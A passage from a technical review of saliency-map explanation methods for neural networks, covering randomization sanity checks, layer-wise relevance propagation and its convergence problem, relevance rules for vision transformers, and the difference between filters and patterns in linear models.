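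Passing the randomization test does much less to show that guided backpropagation explains a particular output. Nie and colleagues had found that learned filters can remove the same parts of the image from a guided picture whichever class we choose. A network trained to ignore baboons may stop passing the baboon's signals to higher layers. The picture would then show what gets through the network as a whole, not what supports "espresso". We could check by making a second picture of the same pair for a different class, such as "banana". If the espresso still stands out, the picture has passed the randomization test without being specific to the class.

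Yona and Greenfeld conclude that when researchers apply the test carefully, it may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods. They do not dispute that a map should depend on the model.

### Multiplying by the image

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the surviving structure comes from multiplying by the input. They ran cascading randomization on an Inception network and computed integrated gradients maps with and without that final multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onward, and SSIM was about half as high. This supports the explanation that the bird stays visible because the maps are multiplied by the image, not because the gradient is insensitive to the weights.

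Their results also depend on the measure. The rank correlation fell close to zero after they randomized the last layer, with or without the multiplication. Both versions therefore pass when judged by rank correlation alone, but one does much worse than the other when judged by SSIM alone.

The multiplication mattered less for text. The researchers tested a language model that judges whether a film review is positive, and the scores changed when the weights became random, with or without the multiplication. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores for each list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel in that sum, so little of the input's structure remains.

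Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that the random network can be a very different function from the trained one. They measured infidelity, which is high when a map poorly predicts how the output responds to small changes in the input. For Inception, infidelity rose as they randomized more layers, in some cases from about 3 to more than 12 million. They suggest that random weights make the function less smooth and its gradients noisier, though they note that this depends on how the researcher draws the weights. Part of the change in a map may therefore come from the random network being less smooth, and not from the method having captured what the trained network learned.

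### Noise passes and strong channels stay strong

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) first show that guided backpropagation did worse in the randomization test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, even though it found regions that mattered substantially more to the network's prediction. To measure how much the regions mattered, they took the 30 that each method scored highest in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced them one after another with a blurred copy, and recorded how far the prediction fell.

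Part of their explanation is that noise scores well on the randomization test. They prove that, under mild conditions, the expected SSIM between two maps is lowest when the maps are unrelated. A program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would therefore get an excellent score. Adebayo and colleagues' own comparison with noise supports this, since it gave values close to zero on every measure. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, so some of the gradient's good score may have nothing to do with what the network learned.

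The gradient still depends on the weights by definition. But we can't conclude from a low similarity score that the gradient is a better explanation than a smoother map with a higher score.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should often survive the early steps of cascading randomization. One of their reasons is that if the lower layers still have their learned weights and don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either. The lake should then stay blank in the map, however random the upper layers are.

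Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of activations feed a unit through random weights, and every activation in the strong group is at least ten times as large as any in the weak group. Their theorem implies that when the strong group raises the unit's value, the chance that the weak group raises it by more is at most about 3%. So if the lower layers respond strongly to a face, the face will probably still influence the unit after the upper layers' weights are randomized. The effect is weaker when strong activations are rare. With 100 weak activations for every strong one, that chance can be as high as 25%.

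Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's values past the next few layers. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. Because the network still behaved much as before, a faithful map should have changed little.

These arguments are convincing for partly randomized networks, and they are a good reason not to rank methods by how fast their maps change. They explain much less about guided backpropagation, whose picture also persisted when every layer was random. Such a network has no learned lower layers to keep the lake blank or the face prominent. The image recovery that Nie and colleagues derived explains that result better.

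The blurring experiment shows that guided backpropagation's pictures are good at finding regions that affect the output, but it doesn't establish that they weight individual pixels correctly. The regions were 8 or 15 pixels wide, and a picture could find such regions just by showing the main object's outlines and omitting plain background. An edge detector would be a useful control, since it can also find the parts of a photograph with the most detail.

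Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the map. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to compare methods that pass.

### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix these problems with two new versions of the test. (They had presented both at a workshop, as *Sanity Checks Revisited*.)

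The smooth version reduces noise by making 50 maps, each from a copy of the image with small random changes, and averaging them before the comparison. It also randomizes the network from the bottom up, so that learned lower layers can't preserve the image's structure. Gradient maps did worse under this version, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, while guided backpropagation's scores barely changed.

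However, the gap between methods did not shrink much. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So the noise that averaging can remove accounts for only a small part of the difference that Adebayo and colleagues found.

The efficient version compares the entropy of maps instead of their individual pixels. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and calculates their entropy, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. It then measures the relative increase in entropy after all the weights become random. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network's output is less informative, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. Under this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient, and no method was best across all the networks and datasets.

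This ranking is hard to interpret because entropy ignores where the scores are. For the three-pixel unit, the gradient is (1, 0, −1). If new weights reversed it to (−1, 0, 1), every important pixel would have the opposite meaning, but the efficient version would measure no change because both maps contain the same three scores and so have the same entropy. A method could also gain entropy by spreading its scores over more values without becoming more accurate. In some settings, random scores ranked above Grad-CAM and averaged gradients.

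Hedström and colleagues checked how reliable each version is by measuring whether its results stay stable under minor changes and respond to disruptive ones. The new versions generally did better than the original, but often by small margins, and none came close to a perfect score. The researchers conclude that no single measure is enough to judge an explanation.

They also report that every method's output changed at least somewhat, so all of them, including guided backpropagation, pass a test that counts any change as sensitivity to the weights. This is a problem for Binder and colleagues' recommendation, because such a test rejects almost nothing. A stricter test would require choosing how large a change must be, which brings back the disputes about noise and similarity measures.

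### What a failure and a pass each prove

If a map hardly changes when random weights replace all the learned ones, it isn't evidence about what the network learned from its training images. The map may still mark the right pixels, as a picture of the digit would on MNIST. But an untrained network would give almost the same map, so the map is no reason to believe that the trained network uses those pixels.

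That conclusion applies to the network, images and measure used in the test. Yona and Greenfeld show that the same method can fail on one task and pass on another. The conclusion is also much weaker if the researcher randomized only the upper layers or dropped the signs of the scores.

Passing this test shows only that the map depends on the weights, and a wrong map can depend on them too. For example, the deconvnet picture of the small unit a = ReLU(h1 − h2 + h3) is (0, 1, 1), which is wrong for all three pixels. If random weights turn the unit into ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3), the deconvnet returns (1, 2, 1). The two pictures are clearly different, so the method passes on this unit even though the original picture is wrong.

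A map can also depend on the weights but not much on the chosen output. For example, Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' test but failed Williamson and colleagues' comparison of classes on ResNet-50.

Adebayo and colleagues started their maps from the network's outputs, so their test needs some changes for hidden units like those Zeiler and Fergus studied. The layers above a hidden unit don't affect its activation, so randomizing them should not change a correct reconstruction. Randomizing only the unit's own incoming weights creates a new unit that has the same input features, so this test is almost the same as Mahendran and Vedaldi's swap. Randomizing the layers below as well tests whether the reconstruction depends on any learned features. The last two randomizations should each change a reconstruction meant to show what drives one unit, provided the unit is active before and after.

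### A routine check

Researchers soon began advertising that their new methods passed the test, as in the title of *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019). *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them. Researchers now often run the test as one of several standard checks, and most of the recent papers covered here draw modest conclusions from it.

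*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomizes layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time. The original structure disappears from the maps immediately, and the paper concludes that its method depends on the learned parameters, which is all the test can support. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes the last three layers of VGG16 and calls the test a complementary diagnostic, while acknowledging Binder and colleagues' criticisms.

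*Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticisms, but the measure it uses instead, a rank correlation without signs, also has problems. Random noise would do just as well on that measure, and dropping the signs hides the change that Adebayo and colleagues saw most clearly in gradient times input.

The choice of similarity measure can still reverse the conclusion. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image model that produces its own map of important patches. After randomization, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, where 1 means an identical pattern. But the overlap between their top 10% of patches was only 0.109, about what chance would give. Both results can be true because the maps are smooth and have no negative values. For example, the maps (10, 11, 10) and (11, 10, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.997, but their highest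 values are in different patches. The paper rightly warns against relying on cosine similarity alone.

Some papers claim more than the test supports. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers, measures how much the maps change, and presents this as a test of "explanation fidelity". Fidelity normally means agreement with how the model works, but a generator of random dots would score almost perfectly on this test. Sarpong and Commey are more careful in their reporting checklist, which describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient. However, they also credit Adebayo and colleagues with finding that the deconvnet fails, although Adebayo and colleagues did not report testing it.

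Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, use Grad-CAM to check that their network relies on the signer's hand and not the background. They randomized the weights in the network's last stage and in the layers that produce the class scores, and judged by eye that the maps became almost uniform. They reasonably conclude that the maps highlight the hand because of the learned weights and not because of edges in the photograph. Their abstract also lists this check among the evidence that "predictions follow the signing hand", but the check can't show that.

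Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence for that claim. Ahmed and Syfullah deleted pixels from 200 images in the order that Grad-CAM ranked them and tracked the probability of the predicted sign. Averaged over the deletions, the probability was 0.081, compared with 0.211 when they deleted pixels in random order. This shows that the highlighted pixels matter more than random ones. But a simple outline of the hand would also beat random deletion if the network relies on the hand, so the experiment doesn't show that Grad-CAM does better than such an outline.

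In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) present an image classifier that divides an object into parts and scores each part using only that part's pixels. Its explanations pass the randomization test, but the researchers base their case for the explanations' accuracy on a separate test, in which they remove parts from the image and measure the effect. The scores predicted these effects with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for competing methods.

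## Relevance propagation and the fading influence of later layers

The pixel values that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation produce have no meaningful sum. Bach and colleagues designed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) so that its pixel values add up to the output being explained. LRP treats that output as an amount of "relevance" and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant, until every pixel has a share. If the shares are right, the map shows which pixels drive the neuron, as Zeiler and Fergus claimed their reconstructions did.

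Researchers mostly apply LRP to class scores, but the calculation can start from any unit, with that unit's activation as the total.

### Two ways to divide an activation

Suppose unit j receives inputs from several units in the layer below. Input i contributes z_ij, which is its activation multiplied by the connecting weight, and z_j is the sum of all the contributions. If unit j has relevance R_j, the basic rule passes it down in proportion to each contribution:

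R_i = sum over j of (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

The small unit a = ReLU(h1 − h2 + h3) has an activation of 1, to which h1 contributes 3, h2 contributes −2 and h3 contributes 0. These contributions are also the shares of h1, h2 and h3. Pixels 1 and 2 supplied h1 in the ratio 2 to 1, and pixels 2 and 3 supplied h2 equally. The pixels' shares are therefore (2, 1 − 1, −1), or (2, 0, −1).

This is the same answer as gradient times input. Sixt and colleagues point out that the basic rule and gradient times input always produce the same map in networks that use only linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling.

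The basic rule also becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of 100 and −99, its inputs get relevance shares of 100 and −99. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small stabilizer to the denominator. A stabilizer of 1 would reduce these shares to 50 and −49.5, which sum to 0.5 instead of 1 because the stabilizer absorbs the rest. Constant terms in the network, called biases, also absorb relevance.

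A second rule avoids the cancellation by ignoring negative contributions. Writing z⁺ for a contribution with negative values set to zero, this positive-only rule is:

R_i = sum over j of (z_ij⁺ / sum over k of z_kj⁺) × R_j

The table applies both rules to unit a and to the earlier unit b = ReLU(h1 − 0.5 × h2), using the same image.

| | Unit a (activation 1) | Unit b (activation 2) |
|---|---|---|
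| Basic rule | (2, 0, −1) | (2, 0.5, −0.5) |
| Positive-only rule | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | (4/3, 2/3, 0) |

Every entry sums to the right activation. But the positive-only rule makes the same two errors on unit a as guided backpropagation, crediting pixel 2 and hiding the suppression by pixel 3. It also gives both units the same pattern, in which pixel 1 is twice as strong as pixel 2 and pixel 3 is blank.

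Other versions keep some of the negative evidence. The αβ-rule multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts β times the negative shares, with α − β = 1. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the positive-only rule, and the most common alternative is α = 2 and β = 1.

### Why the starting point fades

Sixt and colleagues found that the shared pattern in the table is an example of a general problem. Under the positive-only rule, each step down the network multiplies the relevance by a matrix that lists how every unit divides its relevance among its inputs. These matrices have no negative entries, and multiplying by many of them tends to give the same pattern whatever the starting values.

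Suppose every layer has two units, and each passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other. The matrix for each step is A = [[0.7, 0.3], [0.3, 0.7]]. We can start with all the relevance on the first unit, (1, 0), or on the second, (0, 1).

| Multiplications by A | Start at (1, 0) | Start at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) |
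| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

The total is 1 at every step, so relevance is conserved. But the gap between the two units shrinks by 60% each time, and after five steps the result barely depends on which unit we chose.

In the limit, the product of the matrices has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of a single pattern. The starting vector can then change only the pattern's strength and sign. This happens because a non-negative mixture of two vectors always points somewhere between them. Each layer mixes the vectors from the previous one, so the range of possible directions keeps narrowing.

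The proof assumes an infinite sequence of matrices that converges. It also excludes cases in which two units share no inputs, since their relevance would never mix. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the theorem doesn't show how much the starting point still affects the relevance at the pixels, and researchers have to measure it.

Convolution slows the mixing, because a unit passes relevance only to its own receptive field, so two units at distant positions in a feature map will still have different relevance maps. But units at the same position in different feature maps draw on the same inputs, and these are the units that are most important to distinguish in a reconstruction. A positive-only map of a hidden unit may therefore show the right area without showing what the unit responds to there. The problem should be smaller for units in lower layers, which have fewer layers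 beneath them.

### How much survives in real networks

Sixt and colleagues measured the fading with 200 validation images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. For each image, they replaced the relevance at the final layer with five sets of random numbers, sent each set backward, and measured the cosine similarity of the results at every layer.

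With most of the modified methods, the similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the patterns are identical. In the six-layer network, the median similarity for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged. With larger values, such as α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. Weighting negative evidence strongly made the maps noisy.

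They compared positive-only maps of one image in VGG-16 for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both maps from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between them came to just 0.000371. A viewer could not use either map to learn why the network scored one class higher than the other.

These results are strong evidence against reading a positive-only map as an explanation of a particular output, but weaker evidence that the map is wrong about the image as a whole. Sixt and colleagues accept that the problem may matter little in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are informative and the scan contains little conflicting evidence.

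While repeating the randomization test, Sixt and colleagues confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept guided pictures identical when early layers were randomized. This weakens the claim that the pictures stay the same when every layer is randomized. But the guided picture did stay the same when Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer, and Nie and colleagues had separately obtained clear pictures from untrained networks.

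### How DeepLIFT keeps negative evidence

Only two of the backward rules in the study did not converge: the basic rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input, and DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed.

DeepLIFT compares the image with a reference, such as a black or blurred image. It divides the change in the output among the changes in the inputs and tracks positive and negative contributions separately. Either kind can produce the other, so a fall in the activity of a unit that suppresses the output counts as support for the output.

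The earlier network, with y = 1 − h and h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), shows the benefit. At the reference, black (0, 0), h is 1 and y is 0. For the inputs (0.5, 0.25), h falls by 0.75 and y rises by 0.75. DeepLIFT assigns 0.5 to x1 and 0.25 to x2, which adds up to the rise in y. The positive-only rule, like guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, assigns nothing to the inputs. It discards h's negative contribution and leaves all the relevance with the constant 1.

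When both inputs are 1 and the gradient is zero, DeepLIFT still gives each input a score of 0.5, because it measures the whole change from the reference.

Sixt and colleagues tested their explanation by removing DeepLIFT's exchange between positive and negative contributions. The altered version converged, as the theory predicted, which is good evidence that the exchange keeps the starting point's influence from fading. This doesn't show that DeepLIFT's pixel scores are correct, and they still depend on the choice of reference.

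### A different failure from guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation also returns nearly the same picture for different outputs, but for another reason. The values it removes during the backward pass depend on the signal being passed back, so the pass isn't multiplication by one fixed matrix, and the rank-one theorem doesn't apply. The image recovery that Nie and colleagues derived explains the similarity better.

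The two failures also arise in different conditions. Image recovery needs only one convolutional layer, whereas the positive-only rule's map gradually becomes less dependent on its starting point over several layers. If the forward activations are concentrated on one object, the positive-only map can be too, without resembling a copy of the photograph.

### Changing the rules between layers

LRP's developers did not recommend one rule for every layer. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020) explains a classifier of tissue images with the stabilized basic rule in the final classification layer and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. The basic rule lets negative evidence affect the map where the network combines features into a class score.

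Sixt and colleagues tested this combination. On VGG-16, the maps changed when the weights were randomized, so the combination helped. But the change was mostly in how strongly each area showed up, while the fine structure within an area stayed the same. This fits the theory, because convergence begins as soon as the pass reaches the convolutional layers.

The combination did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. That network averages each of its last feature maps over all positions before computing class scores, so every position receives the same signal at the start of the backward pass. The last convolutional layers have only 7 by 7 positions, and a few 3 by 3 filters can mix relevance across most of them.

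Gu and colleagues tried another repair, called contrastive maps. They made one map for the chosen class and a second for all the other classes, scaled both to the same total, and subtracted the second from the first. In the two-unit example, the two starts gave (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505) after five steps. Subtracting the second result from the first gives about (0.01, −0.01), which correctly shows which unit each start favoured.

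Sixt and colleagues object that this subtraction leaves the underlying convergence in place. The objection is fair, but the subtraction can recover real information as long as some difference remains. However, scaling the result for display can make a difference that was 1% of the original relevance look like the main reason for the output, and after enough layers the remaining difference may be no larger than the computer's rounding error.

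### Finding the object that a question asks about

LRP's developers replied to Sixt and colleagues in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, the benchmark that scores a map by how much of it falls on the object the question is about. Arras, Osman and Samek used 39,761 simple questions, and the network answered 98.2% of them correctly.

| Method | Average share of the map on the right object | Average share on any object |
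|---|---|---|
| LRP, best version | 85% | 96% |
| Positive-only rule in every layer | 80% | 90% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 97% |
| Guided backpropagation | 58% | 72% |
| Gradient | 49% | 66% |
| Deconvnet | 18% | 29% |
| Grad-CAM | 9% | 32% |

Guided backpropagation ranked in the middle of the full list, and the deconvnet ranked second from last. About 71% of the deconvnet's score fell on the plain grey background. The network has no max pooling, so the deconvnet had no switches to guide it, which probably explains much of its poor result.

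The best version of LRP used the positive-only rule, which Sixt and colleagues had criticized most, in every hidden layer and a special rule for the pixels. Using the basic rule for the last three layers did no better, and using it throughout did very poorly. Arras and colleagues suggest that convergence may matter only in very deep networks, since theirs had 12 layers. That explanation is doubtful, because Sixt and colleagues found almost complete convergence in a network with six.

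A better explanation is that the two experiments vary different things. Sixt and colleagues keep the image and forward pass the same and change the output they explain. In CLEVR-XAI, the question is an input to the network, so a new question changes the activations in the layers that combine it with the image. The positive-only rule uses those activations to divide relevance, so it can highlight a cyan sphere when the question is about it, even if the starting output has little influence on the map.

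We could check this by making maps for two different answers, such as "metal" and "rubber", to the same question about the same image. If both maps highlight the sphere equally, they show which object the network processed but not what supports either answer. Arras and colleagues made maps only for the answer the network gave.

They also argue that similar maps for different classes may be reasonable in ordinary image classification. A classifier detects all the important features in a photograph and weights them differently for each class only in its last layer, so the classes share much of the processing. This is a good reason not to demand completely separate maps. But in the last layer, a pointed ear may count as evidence for "cat" and against "dog", and a map of contributions should show that difference.

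The ranking is also limited because Arras and colleagues tried several settings for each method, along with ten ways to combine the colour channels, and reported whichever did best on the same questions. Doing this for every method doesn't obviously favour LRP, but someone using a method on a new network would not have the answers needed to tune it. Integrated gradients, for example, scored only 27% with its usual black baseline.

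The benchmark also assumes that the network uses the object the question is about. Arras and colleagues defend this assumption with questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. LRP scored 87% on these questions, guided backpropagation 64% and the deconvnet 24%, all close to or somewhat above their scores on the full set. Since the network nearly always answers correctly, it must get the colour from the right object. It may still use other objects to work out which one the question refers to, and it could use shadows, which the benchmark counts as background. Removing each object and measuring the change in the answer would test the assumption without relying on the maps.

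Even if the assumption is right, the scores concern whole objects and not the ranking of pixels within them.

### Relevance through attention

Many newer image networks are vision transformers, and the original LRP rules are not sufficient for them. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers. Its attention layers then update each patch with a weighted average of information from all the patches. The network also calculates these weights from the image, using the softmax function, which makes them positive and ensures they sum to 1.

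When the network multiplies an attention weight by a value from another patch, both numbers depend on the image, so it is unclear how much relevance each should receive. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and a rescaling step called LayerNorm as the main reasons earlier explanations were unreliable. Its solution, now known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. The resulting map shows what information the patches supplied, but not why the network attended to them.

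Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, include the attention weights. Their method gives half of the relevance to the weight and half to the value, then sends the weight's half back through the softmax. For the softmax they use this rule, where x_i is an input, s_i is the matching output and R'_i is the relevance of that output:

R_i = x_i × (R'_i − s_i × sum of all R')

If two inputs are both zero, the softmax outputs 0.5 for each, although neither input provides any evidence. The rule gives both inputs zero relevance and assigns the relevance to a hidden constant term instead. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is more accurate than dividing the relevance between inputs that did not contribute to the output, so they deliberately give up strict conservation at this step.

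Vision transformers also produced noisy maps, so AttnLRP uses another compromise, the γ-rule, in their linear layers. This rule increases positive weights by a fraction γ before dividing the relevance. With contributions of 3 and −2 and a total relevance of 1, the basic rule gives shares of 3 and −2. Setting γ to 0.25 gives about 2.14 and −1.14, and a very large γ gives nearly 1 and 0, as the positive-only rule does. A higher γ therefore makes a cleaner map by removing negative evidence, but keeping that evidence prevented convergence.

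It is unclear which treatment of attention is better. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores from CP-LRP and AttnLRP with the effect of removing each input from a language model that judges the tone of reviews. CP-LRP agreed better with removal, especially in the middle and later layers, although AttnLRP had done better in tests that insert or delete many inputs in order of their scores. This result may not extend from words to image patches.

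### What a correct total leaves open

You et al. also give a simple example of why conservation is not enough. Suppose a network computes x1 × x2 × x3 for the inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If it multiplies the first two numbers first, AttnLRP's equal split gives (6, 6, 12). If it multiplies the last two first, the split gives (12, 6, 6). Both maps add up to 24, but the first assigns the most relevance to the third input and the second assigns the most to the first input, even though the two networks compute the same function.

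Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24. The three removal effects add up to 72, so no division of 24 among the inputs can match them. Treating the inputs equally would give each 8, which neither version does. Achtibat and colleagues accept that many decompositions conserve relevance and that a faithful one must also approximate how the function behaves.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) shows that an incorrect relevance total can be as hard to notice as an incorrect division of relevance. The study examined transformers that merge patches as the image passes through the network. AttnLRP has no rules for these merging steps. When the researchers applied it anyway, the relevance summed to zero on four of five networks and to about three times the class score on the fifth. Yet in 80% to 98% of images, the highest-scoring pixel was on the object. A fixed blob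 in the centre of the image also did well on this test, because the objects were large and central.

HiLRP adds rules for the missing steps and, by default, treats attention weights as constants. In the researchers' comparison, this treatment kept 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29. But AttnLRP's rule located the object better on a standard vision transformer.

Nishankar and colleagues prove that relevance is conserved between patches, apart from what constants and stabilizers absorb. In their main test, however, the total relevance at the pixels ranged from 0.13 to 0.77 of the class score. They attribute this shortfall to the γ-rule in the first layers. They acknowledge that γ affects which pixels stand out and that the theory does not determine its value.

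The relevance assigned to the pixels can correctly add up to less than the activation, since constants may supply part of it. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds that transformers also receive information about each patch's position, and that earlier methods broke conservation by ignoring it. If a unit responds partly because a patch is at the top of the image, assigning all of the relevance to the patch's colours would make the map misleading even though the total matched the activation.

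To test the shares themselves, Nishankar and colleagues compared maps with estimated Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an image region over many possible orders. On Swin-T, HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.53, compared with 0.52 for Grad-CAM, which doesn't conserve relevance. On EfficientViT-B2, the correlations were 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM, probably because that network lacks the kind of final feature map that Grad-CAM needs. The comparison used 50 images and whole regions, so it offers little evidence about individual pixels, and correlations of around 0.5 leave a lot of room for error even in how the maps rank regions.

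A pixel map can also hide differences higher in the network. *Playing the Network Backward* describes LRP as a large set of weighted paths from the output to the pixels and measures the distance between two such sets. This distance separated trained networks from randomized ones even when their pixel maps looked similar. Many different sets of paths can add up to the same score at each pixel, so checking that the scores have the right total does not show whether the paths were right.

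## A linear neuron whose exact weights mislead

Many of the maps so far were wrong because a backward rule discarded part of the signal, or were hard to judge because the network was too deep to solve by hand. A single linear neuron has neither problem, and its gradient is exact for changes of any size. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) use such a neuron to argue that a map can be free of error and still not show what a neuron detects.

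Their neuron receives two pixels. Pixel 1 contains a signal s plus a distractor d, and pixel 2 contains only the distractor. For example, pixel 1 might show a pale mark on a wall and pixel 2 the bare wall beside it. The mark adds brightness s to pixel 1, and the lighting adds brightness d to both pixels. The neuron's weights are (1, −1), so its output is (s + d) − d = s, however bright the lighting is.

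If the signal is 3 and the distractor is 2, the pixels are (5, 2) and the output is 3.

| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 5 | −2 |
| Fall in output when set to black | 5 | −2 |
| The signal in the image | 3 | 0 |

Because the neuron has no ReLU, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation return the gradient, and the basic relevance rule returns gradient times input, as before. All these methods give pixel 2 a substantial score, although it contains none of the signal.

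### Why the weights follow the distractor

For the output to contain the signal at full strength, the weight on pixel 1 must be 1. For the output to stay the same when the lighting changes, the lighting's effects through the two pixels must cancel. If pixel 2 received only half as much light as pixel 1, the weights would have to be (1, −2). Pixel 2 would then have the weight with the larger magnitude, even though the signal would still be only in pixel 1.

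The example comes from brain research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues use a heartbeat as the distractor in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). They call the weights a filter, because the weights extract the signal, and call the signal's own direction in the data its pattern. In another of their examples, the second of two sensors has almost no correlation with the condition of interest (0.04), yet the best linear classifier gives it twice the weight of the first. This raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92. They warn that a surgeon who took large weights to mark the site of a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

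They also show how to get from the filter to the pattern. For one neuron with output y, the pattern's value at pixel i is

cov(x_i, y) / var(y)

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and it is zero if they are independent. Suppose that the signal and distractor are independent across images and each has a variance of 1. Since y = s,

- cov(x1, y) = cov(s + d, s) = var(s) + cov(d, s) = 1 + 0 = 1
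- cov(x2, y) = cov(d, s) = 0
- var(y) = var(s) = 1

The pattern is therefore (1, 0). Multiplying it by the output of 3 gives (3, 0), which is the signal in this image.

We could not have computed this answer from the weights alone, because the formula also depends on how the pixels vary across images. The filter and the pattern point in the same direction if the pixels are uncorrelated and equally variable, but neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually strongly correlated.

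### What the neuron detects and what it uses

The bare wall carries no information about how pale the mark is, so a correct picture of what the neuron detects should leave pixel 2 blank. But darkening pixel 2 from 2 to 1 raises the output from 3 to 4, so a correct picture of what the neuron uses should include pixel 2, with a negative sign.

Unlike editing one pixel, dimming the light changes both. If the distractor falls from 2 to 1, the pixels become (4, 1) and the output stays at 3. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, make the same point with an almost identical example and question whether the meaning of "using a feature" is clear. They propose that a method should mark an input as important only if that input is statistically associated with the quantity the model predicts. An input like pixel 2, which improves a prediction without being predictive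 itself, is called a suppressor.

Confusing the two questions can lead to bad decisions. In a hiring model, a large weight on a protected attribute could mean that the model discriminates, or that it is subtracting the attribute's influence from other inputs. *Feature salience* (2026) describes image classifiers that may use a watermark only to remove unwanted variation. The classifiers did equally well on images without the watermark, so an engineer who saw it highlighted and tried to correct the model might only make it worse.

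The proposed requirement is sensible for someone who wants to learn about the world from a model, but it is less suitable for finding out what drives a neuron, because a pattern depends on the images as well as the neuron. If the signal and distractor had a covariance of 0.5, the pattern would be (1.5, 0.5), even though the neuron's weights were the same. A pattern can also give a nonzero value to a pixel that the neuron doesn't use. If a third pixel contained a clean copy of the signal but had a weight of zero, its pattern value would be 1, yet painting over it would not change the output.

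Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right kind of Shapley value depends on the application. Interventional values break the correlations between inputs, and observational values keep them. For loan applicants, changing the inputs ranked highest by interventional values lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those ranked highest by observational values. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, observational values found more of the right genes. But they gave credit to body mass index in a mortality model that did not have it as an input.

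For the two-pixel neuron, the interventional values are (5, −2) if both sources average zero. The observational values can be worked out if both sources also have Gaussian distributions. Learning that pixel 1 is 5 then raises the expected output from 0 to 2.5, because signal and distractor are equally likely to have produced the brightness, and learning that pixel 2 is 2 raises it to 3. In the opposite order, pixel 2 adds nothing and pixel 1 adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives (2.75, 0.25). Pixel 2 therefore scores 0.25 with observational values, −2 with interventional values and zero with the pattern. All three scores are calculated correctly, and Sarpong and Commey treat the two kinds of Shapley value as answers to different questions.

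Kindermans and colleagues say that the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation fail to produce the "theoretically correct explanation" of a linear model. That is true if an explanation has to show the signal. But an explanation of which pixels drive the neuron should include pixel 2, because changing that pixel changes the activation. A viewer would be wrong only to conclude that the neuron detects something at pixel 2.

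### PatternNet

Kindermans and colleagues extended patterns to deep networks with PatternNet, which runs the gradient's backward pass but replaces each neuron's weights with a pattern learned from training images. For ReLU neurons, they learn one pattern from the images that activate the neuron and another from the rest, since the weights need to cancel distractors only when the neuron is active. A companion method, PatternAttribution, multiplies the patterns by the weights to give each pixel a share of the output. Both methods return (3, 0) for the two-pixel neuron.

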